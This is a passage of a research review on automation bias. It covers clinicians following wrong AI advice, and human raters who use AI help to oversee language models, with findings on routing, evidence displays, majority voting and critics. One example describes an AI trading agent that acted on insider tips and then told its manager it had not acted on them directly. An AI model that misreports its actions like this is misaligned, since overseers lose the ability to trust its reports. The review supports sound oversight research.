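In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

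| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to choose the correct category, but they still chose the wrong one most of the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category.

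Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so the radiologists might have made some of these mistakes anyway. The ten correct suggestions at the start also misled participants about the system's reliability. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

The screen could also show a heatmap, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. All participants used the same interface, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmap helped or harmed them.

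AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports a more recent experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues that did include unaided readings. Ten readers judged mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median share of these 14 that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when they used the tool. This is overreliance in the strict sense, because the same people had done better without it.

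Eye tracking showed that readers looked around slightly less on these cases when they had the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the drop in detection, so less looking probably doesn't fully explain that drop.

The tool's false alarms did less harm. When it marked something on a healthy case, readers still judged the case healthy 39% of the time, up from 21% when they read without the tool. Some of this improvement may come from reading the cases a second time. Still, as in Carton and colleagues' study of toxic comments, highlights seem to cause more trouble by what they leave out than by what they mark.

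### Advice from an AI or a colleague

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors treat advice differently if they think it comes from an AI. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis and a list of findings that supported it. Two of the eight diagnoses, chosen at random for each person, were wrong. Human experts prepared all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from a system called CHEST-AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

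The paper gives the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong advice, and the share of doctors who caught both errors or neither. One can estimate from these figures how often each group accepted the advice.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses accepted (estimate) | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (estimate) | 50% | 62% |
| Doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
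| Doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |

The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to anyone's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale if they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't stop them from following it. They also rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, so they noticed some difference in quality, but they still accepted the wrong advice half the time. A hospital therefore can't assume that a radiologist who expresses doubts about AI will catch its mistakes.

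Wrong advice did the most harm on X-rays where the problem was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors are known to miss problems. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of practice, predicted who would accept wrong advice.

### Boxes, example images and heatmaps

Gaube and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of supporting findings, but a 2024 experiment used the same eight cases to compare two kinds of explanation. Its 220 participants, most of them still in training, were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. A simulated tool called ChestAId again gave six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. Some doctors saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with the patient's. Three radiologists had prepared all the boxes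 and comparisons by hand.

| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on correct advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes helped doctors when ChestAId's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference between doctors who saw boxes and those who didn't was small and could easily be chance. One X-ray showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 doctors who saw the correct advice with a box got it right. When ChestAId instead labeled it a pleural plaque (a thickening of the lining around the lung) and drew a box, only 3 of 23 doctors got it right.

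Accuracy when the advice was wrong seems much lower among the doctors who used ChestAId than in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues. This is partly because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whereas the doctors who used ChestAId had to name the right condition.

The researchers also measured how quickly doctors agreed with the advice, treating speed as a sign that they had accepted it without checking. Doctors agreed faster with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was correct or wrong. Their expertise therefore didn't prevent the quick acceptance that explanations often produce in crowdworkers. But every group saw an explanation with the diagnosis, so the experiment can't show that boxes are worse than no explanation.

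Other experiments did include that comparison. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Explanations could still be useful if they reveal that a model is faulty, as LIME did with the classifier that relied on message headers. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing clinicians predictions from an ordinary model and from one with a systematic bias. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read nine descriptions of patients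 with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The study randomly assigned 226 of them to see predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions without explanations.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, reports that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model and its explanations than they were without AI, and 11.3 points less accurate with biased predictions. Explanations did not prevent this drop. The clinicians knew the diseases, but to benefit from the explanations they also had to recognise a strange highlight as a sign that the model was faulty, which takes some knowledge of machine learning or of this model's errors.

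*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

### Diagnoses from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, whereas researchers chose the errors in the experiments with simulated tools. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked them to write down a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step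 reasoning.

| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct diagnoses accepted | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

A range in the table means that the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

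The reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors, as Spitzer and colleagues conclude, but only in comparison with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw little or no explanation. They scored higher because they accepted more of the correct diagnoses, and because GPT-4 was right about one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step. Judging by the published percentages, these two differences account for the whole seven-point lead over the group that saw only a diagnosis.

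Radiologists also don't seem to have relied on the quality of the reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning contained an error, they accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. An analysis that adjusts for GPT-4's accuracy still favours step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.016), so the format may well help, though apparently not by exposing errors.

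All the groups were less accurate than GPT-4 alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that found a similar gap. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access could have scored much higher by accepting more of what the model wrote.

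People who know the subject seem to gain less from a language model, and also to lose less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from language models made less experienced doctors more accurate but did not improve the specialists' results. The gains shrank markedly when the models' answers were biased, and additional reasoning from the model did not restore them.

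### Errors that rarely occur

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when finding them is their job. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did.

*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives the usual explanation, which is that people who rarely find a target stop looking sooner and decide it is absent before their eyes have reached it. They may also get so used to answering "absent" that they press the button too quickly.

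Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work, where cancer is much rarer.

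The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments in which researchers tried several methods, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of cases with many targets and telling people whether they were right, but this also caused more false alarms.

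Someone who checks an AI's verdicts is looking for the wrong ones, which are rare. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would see a missed cancer about once in 2,500 to 3,300 mammograms. In the test by Yan Chen and colleagues, 14 of 60 mammograms had a missed cancer.

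The other experiments also contain far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In both chest X-ray experiments, a quarter of the diagnoses were wrong, and 30% of the mammogram categories were wrong after the first ten. This rate probably keeps participants more alert than they would be at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) raises the concern that a reading list with an unusual number of cancers can shift radiologists' threshold without their noticing.

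Experts may well accept a larger share of wrong verdicts in practice than in these experiments, although there would be far fewer wrong verdicts to accept. This is an inference from research on visual search, because none of the experiments varied how often the AI was wrong. Experts could also accept a smaller share in practice, because participants in an online study have no patient to worry about, and Gaube and colleagues deliberately included X-rays that doctors often misread.

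### Better judgment or more willingness to override

Expertise might change how well doctors tell correct advice from wrong advice (discrimination, *d′*) and how readily they accept advice in general (acceptance tendency, *c*). Based on the estimated acceptance rates from Gaube and colleagues, *d′* was about 1.3 for radiologists and 0.4 for the other doctors, so radiologists were much better at telling correct advice from wrong. Their *c* was about −0.7, compared with −0.5 for the other doctors, so if anything, radiologists leaned slightly more towards accepting advice.

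A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), suggests the opposite. Nine readers judged scans with and without AI, including some where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how often they correctly rated those scans as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
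|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups read these scans equally well without the AI, so experience seems to have affected only how they responded to it. Each group had only about three readers, so a few individuals could account for the difference. The figures cover only false alarms, so we can't tell whether experienced readers were better at recognising them or just less willing to follow the AI.

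Better judgment alone doesn't solve the problem of rare errors. If accepting a wrong verdict and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, the cut-off that gives the most correct decisions is

*c* = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d′*

where *p* is again the share of verdicts that are correct. For a radiologist with a *d′* of 1.3, the best cut-off lets through about 57% of wrong verdicts if a quarter of all verdicts are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, it lets through about 99%. A radiologist who simply wants to be right as often as possible should then accept almost everything.

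If a hospital makes its radiologists stricter when errors are rare, they will reject many correct verdicts for each error they catch. At the rates from the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists who check 1,000 verdicts, 20 of them wrong, would catch about 10 errors and reject more than 90 correct verdicts.

To avoid this problem, reviewers need to get better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, and knowing where a particular model tends to fail could help. Gaube and colleagues suggest introducing doctors to a new system with a set of test cases that show its strengths and weaknesses. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports a similar call for training on common AI failures. It also reports a call for a first reading without AI, one of the forcing procedures that Buçinca and colleagues tried. None of the medical experiments above tested such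 training, though some people who rate language models improve with practice.

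## Assisted raters checking language models

Developers of language models pay people to rate the models' answers, and use the ratings to train and test new models. As the answers get longer and more technical, raters need help, which often comes from another AI model. When that help includes that model's conclusions, raters tend to agree with it more and correct fewer of its errors. In one experiment, raters who saw only the evidence avoided this problem, but the evidence stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

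### When a team beats its better member

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of many experiments on people working with AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Teams are more likely to outperform both if the people are already more accurate than the AI, or if the AI does only part of the task.

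Overseers of language models often start from the less favourable position, because an AI model already judges the answers more accurately than the raters do. But even a model that is better on average may be worse on some cases. An organisation can let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to people, which researchers call hybridisation or routing by confidence. The change in accuracy compared with the AI alone is

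gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on those cases).

So people only have to beat the AI on the cases they receive.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. The researchers used the majority view of three people specially trained in fact-checking as the correct label.

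The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotes, explain what the quotes implied for each claim and then give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded outputs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with this verdict, and it was fairly well calibrated.

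The AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 Prolific workers who checked them with web access but no AI help were right 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%), still below the AI.

The AI's confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences. The AI was right on about 60.5% of these, while people's majority vote was right on about 71.3%. Letting people decide these 280 sentences and the AI decide the others raised total accuracy to 89.3%, about 31 more correct sentences than the AI got alone (p = 0.012). The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

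### Evidence without a verdict

The AI checker might still help people with the sentences it was unsure about, although it was less accurate than they were. To test this, Jain and colleagues drew participants from the same pool as before and divided them into ten groups of about 72 people. They tried to spread participants from the first experiment evenly across the groups. One group worked without AI help, and each of the others saw a different part of the checker's output.

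In the paper's example, the sentence being checked describes strawberries as a good source of vitamin C. The evidence is a set of quotes with links. According to one, adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and according to another, 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. In its reasoning, the AI compares the two amounts and concludes that the claim holds, and its verdict is "accurate". A rater who sees only the quotes has to compare the amounts without the AI.

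The table shows results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. The last two columns are also estimates. They count a rating as acceptance if it matched the AI's verdict, even if the rater never saw that verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, all 280 | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Discrimination *d′* | Acceptance tendency *c* |
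|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict agreed with the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help (p < 0.001), which is overreliance in the strict sense, even though the screen warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. Evidence alone helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. It seems to have made them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with little change in how readily they agreed.

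One likely reason is that the AI could find useful quotes but draw the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees only the quotes can draw a better conclusion. Si and colleagues found something similar with passages from Wikipedia, though they didn't select claims that the AI was unsure about.

Other displays help to separate the effects of the parts:

- Verdict and confidence score, without evidence or reasoning: raters did worse on the AI's errors than people without help (p = 0.042).
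- Verdict alone: raters also did worse on the errors, but the difference could be chance.
- Search results alone: raters did about as well as people without help, although they took longer per sentence than any other group.
- Two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not: raters were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest score of any group, though not significantly below the group without help.

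The opposing arguments didn't cause overreliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right either. Jain and colleagues point out that this display had twice as much text as the next longest one and that they hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides. Raters may have ignored the arguments.

The advantage of showing evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers compared nine displays with one baseline, and only evidence significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the displays had any effect and the nine tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low nearly 20% of the time. The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict is much harder to attribute to chance.

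Whether evidence is the best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict would be more accurate overall than those who saw the evidence whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences because the researchers had picked out the doubtful ones. An organisation that tests a display on all its cases may therefore choose one that harms accuracy on the cases it sends to people.

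Paying raters for accuracy didn't eliminate overreliance. In further groups, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the items the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67% (p = 0.049). But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those items than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, perhaps because participants there could be sure of finding the error if they traced the path, whereas a rater who looks harder at a plausible argument may still not find what is wrong with it.

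### After more practice

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to see whether evidence would improve the combined system, so they opened a new round to all previous participants. In a later round, they compared practised raters with and without help. The table shows accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when people decide the 280 doubtful ones by majority vote.

| Who decided the 280 sentences | Total accuracy |
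|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| People without help, first round | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, after earlier rounds | 91.3% |
| Practised people without help, last round | 90.3% |
| Practised people with evidence, last round | 90.5% |
| Practised people with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, last round | 88.9% |

Jain and colleagues emphasise the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, but the people who saw evidence in that comparison had more practice than those who didn't, which could explain part of the rise. The last round is a fairer test, and evidence added only 0.2 percentage points there. Scores in that round aren't directly comparable with the 91.3%, because each sentence had fewer ratings and a vote among fewer people is usually less accurate.

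Individual raters working without help had improved, from 67.3% accuracy when the researchers first tested the displays to 74.1% on the 280 sentences in the last round. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. The fullest display, which added reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, reduced it to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Raters who saw everything except the confidence score also did slightly worse than those without help, but the difference was not significant.

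Raters who can find good evidence themselves have less to gain from an AI's search and more correct judgements to lose by following its verdict. The raters had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so the experiment can't show how much practice it takes to reach this point. An organisation that tests its tools on new recruits could easily keep a display that makes them less accurate once they have experience.

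### Two candidate answers

Fact-checking suits routing and evidence because people can look things up. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, including questions about long texts, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI they used, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%.

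The researchers then took 122 questions on which the AI had especially low confidence. Some people answered these alone. Others saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. One might expect a second candidate to make people compare the answers instead of accepting the first. The published averages imply the following counts of individual responses:

| | Without help | With two candidates | Change |
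|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, AI right | 60 of 138 (43.5%) | 84 of 138 (60.9%) | +17.4 points |
| Correct responses, AI wrong | 44 of 228 (19.3%) | 56 of 228 (24.6%) | +5.3 points |

The gain from the AI's help was significant when the AI was right (p = 0.006), but not when it was wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. In the strict sense, that would mean people did worse on the AI's errors with help than without it, but they did no worse and, if anything, slightly better. Overreliance in the broad sense means accepting the AI's wrong answer, and these figures don't show how often that happened. Many questions had several wrong answers, so a person who answered incorrectly may have chosen a different wrong answer from the AI's.

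The result shows that the help was less useful when people most needed it. When the AI's first answer was wrong, its second was sometimes right, but Xu and colleagues found that people tended to settle on the first and discount the second even when the second was right. On tedious tasks, some people used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

Also, without help, people correctly answered fewer than one in five of the questions the AI got wrong, so even strong overreliance could have lowered their score on those questions by only 19 points. An experiment would detect harm better if it used questions where people can correct more of the AI's errors.

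The researchers also tried dividing each question into smaller ones. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the others, and the AI combined the results. This helped with long texts and with facts that people could look up separately. But on the deception tasks, none of the final answers in the low-confidence set were correct. The AI had divided the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. In a conversation about gardening, for example, people received questions about gardening and never had to consider whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

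### More agreement, fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Most of the tasks resemble oversight work. Raters decided whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously during a long task. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

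The researchers wanted to know how much people could add to a model, which depends on whether the two make different mistakes. They define two measures:

- **Opportunity** is the share of all items that people get right and the model gets wrong.
- **Risk** is the share of all items that the model gets right and people get wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, answered about 65.3% of the items correctly, and people without help answered about 62.5% correctly. People were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of the items (the opportunity), while the model was right and people were wrong on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect router, which always picks a correct answer when either side has one, would reach 78.0%, the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. Its lead over the better of the two equals the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here is 12.7 percentage points.

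On seven of the eight datasets, people without help also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall, but it shared more of Sonnet's mistakes than they did.

The researchers then tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit. The table compares raters with and without this help. The assisted raters' opportunity and risk figures are estimates from the published averages.

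| | Sonnet: people without help | Sonnet: people with candidates | Gemini: people without help | Gemini: people with smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People's accuracy on the model's errors | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| Perfect router's lead over the better source | 12.7 points | 7.1 points | 13.2 points | 6.9 points |

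Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. With Sonnet's candidates, the number of errors that people could have corrected fell from about 500 to about 280. The averages barely show this decline because people did better on the items that the models got right, by 7.3 points with candidates and 11.5 points with smaller questions. Those gains do little for oversight, because the models had already answered those items correctly.

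For instructions to a household robot, help made people less accurate on detailed unsafe plans. People without help gave the right answer on 89.7% of these plans, compared with 81.2% for people given Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% for people given Gemini's smaller questions. People with help did better on safe plans, so average accuracy alone could hide the loss.

Showing raters alternatives rarely helped when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong. Even when another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the correct one only 11% of the time on one deception dataset and 16% of the time on a task about which of two replies a user had preferred, which is worse than choosing at random. The interface didn't show which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so raters must have found the reasons for the wrong answer more convincing.

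Raters who were given Gemini's smaller questions mostly reviewed answers that Gemini had already supplied. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the answers, and 86.5% of sessions contained no blank questions.

The drop on the models' errors fits the strict sense of overreliance, but the help may not have caused it. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show whether they assigned people at random. For the robot task, only 11 people rated without help, while 43 worked with Gemini's smaller questions. If those 11 were unusually careful, the help would look worse than it was.

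The comparison also uses errors the models made when answering independently, and the advice shown to raters sometimes differed from those answers. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering independently but not when assisting raters. This probably contributed to one of the worst results, a 26.3-point fall in overall accuracy on factual questions with Sonnet's candidates.

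Even so, a difference between the groups of people is unlikely to explain the pattern. Less careful raters would normally do worse on all items, but people with help did better on the items the models got right and worse on the items they got wrong. Greater willingness to agree with the model explains both changes. Kim and colleagues, in a randomised experiment, and Jain and colleagues, in a controlled comparison, found a similar increase in agreement with wrong answers.

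### Why a majority vote may not help

An obvious safeguard is to ask several people. A majority vote removes errors when each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong, but it adds errors when each is more likely to be wrong. If three reviewers decide independently and each accepts a wrong verdict with probability *a*, then the majority accepts it with probability

*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*).

The two terms are the probabilities that all three reviewers accept and that exactly two do. For *a* = 0.7, they add up to 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so the majority vote is worse than a single reviewer.

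| Chance that each reviewer accepts a wrong verdict | Majority of three accepts it | Majority of five accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 |

The hypothetical reviewer described at the start, who saw explanations, accepted 90% of correct verdicts and 70% of wrong ones. A majority of three such reviewers would accept 97% of correct verdicts and 78% of wrong ones. On the same 100 verdicts, of which 20 are wrong, accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%, but the reviewers would catch only about 4 errors instead of 6. An organisation that measured only accuracy would conclude that the extra reviewers were worth paying for.

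One option is to accept a verdict only if all three reviewers accept it. This would catch about 13 of the 20 errors but also reject about 22 of the 80 correct verdicts. Three independent votes provide more information than one, and the rule for combining them should depend on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

Real reviewers aren't independent, especially if they all see the same advice, so a majority vote can remove errors that a few of them make at random but keeps errors that most of them find convincing. Suppose each reviewer accepts 40% of wrong verdicts on average. If this rate were the same for every verdict, a majority of three would accept only 35%. If instead half of the wrong verdicts come with persuasive reasons, and each reviewer accepts 70% of those and 10% of the others, the average is still 40%, but the majority accepts about 41%.

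In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, majority voting raised the accuracy of raters who saw only evidence from 75.1% to 84.5% on the 280 doubtful sentences. For raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, voting would probably have slightly lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong. Individually, they were right on only about 45% of those sentences, and a majority of three independent votes at that rate would be right about 43% of the time.

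The results of Xu and colleagues hint at the same problem. As the table above shows, individuals correctly answered more of the questions the AI got wrong when they saw two candidate answers. The majority vote was correct on 19 of those 76 questions without this help and 17 with it. The difference is tiny, but the additional correct responses did not produce more correct majorities.

The falls that Shi and colleagues report, from 36.7% to 20.6% and from 36.2% to 21.8%, already come from three-person votes. In one of their examples, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. The official label was "not deceptive" because the message disclosed the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's candidates gave a reason for each side, and all three raters who saw them answered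 that the message was deceptive. These raters reported less confidence than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have chosen the answer despite doubting it.

Before publishing their results, Shi and colleagues also corrected two problems that had distorted their comparisons of raters with and without help. Their data for factual questions initially contained about seven responses per item without help and about three with it. The larger panels voted more accurately, which made the unassisted raters look better than they were. On another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted responses because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made the help look better than it was.

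### Deciding when to ask a person

Routing has worked less well on these broader tasks than it did on the 1,918 sentences. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence didn't reliably identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was far too small to establish such a slight improvement.

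The formula for the gain explains the difference. The fact-checking AI was about 11 points less accurate than a majority vote of people on its 280 doubtful sentences. On Xu and colleagues' 122 doubtful questions, a majority vote was right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Low confidence showed that the questions were difficult, but people found them difficult too, so sending them all to people gained nothing.

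Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since a perfect router would have gained over 12 points. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and confidence score. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. On the deception and robot tasks, several routers all missed the same set of about 59% of the corrections people could have made. The models often repeated the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, so their confidence was high and the router never consulted a person.

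Helping raters can make a combined system worse at correcting the model's errors. A router already uses the model's answer on most items the model gets right, so raters are mainly useful when they disagree with its wrong answers. Averaged over datasets, the share of Sonnet's errors that the combined system corrected was 7.2 points lower when raters saw Sonnet's candidates than when they had no help. With Gemini's smaller questions, the drop was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

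The trading agent's report was among the items on which the model's confidence was low enough for a router to send it to people. People without help would have corrected the model's answer, but those who saw the candidates would have repeated it.

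## Critiques, debates and training on reviewers' approval

An explanation usually supports the answer the reviewer has to check. Two other designs have a model argue against it. A critic lists flaws in the answer, and in a debate two models defend different answers and a judge picks one. Critics help people find flaws they would have missed, but they also report flaws that don't exist. Debate has made human judges more accurate in some recent experiments, though they still picked the wrong answer between 30% and almost 50% of the time.

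These mistakes matter more when developers train a model on people's approval, because the model learns to produce more of whatever people approve.

### What a critic does

A critic is a language model that is given a question and an answer and comments on what is wrong with the answer. The reviewer checks the comments, discards the bad ones and then accepts or rejects the answer. This saves work only if checking a comment is easier than finding the flaw without help.

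*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example of a critique that is easy to check. A program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's location started with those characters. The critic model commented that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer who had missed the problem can confirm it in seconds, since "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". If the comment were about an obscure software library, a reviewer who had never used the library would have to look it up or accept the comment without checking.

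The critic can also be wrong. In the hypothetical example of 100 answers, 80 of them correct, suppose the critic flags a real flaw in 15 of the 20 wrong answers and a nonexistent flaw in 24 of the 80 correct ones. A reviewer who believes every comment catches 15 errors, up from 10 without help, but also rejects 24 correct answers, so their accuracy falls from 74% to 71%. If they recognise 12 of the 24 false comments as false and believe the rest, their accuracy rises to 83%.

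### Critics for summaries, code and papers

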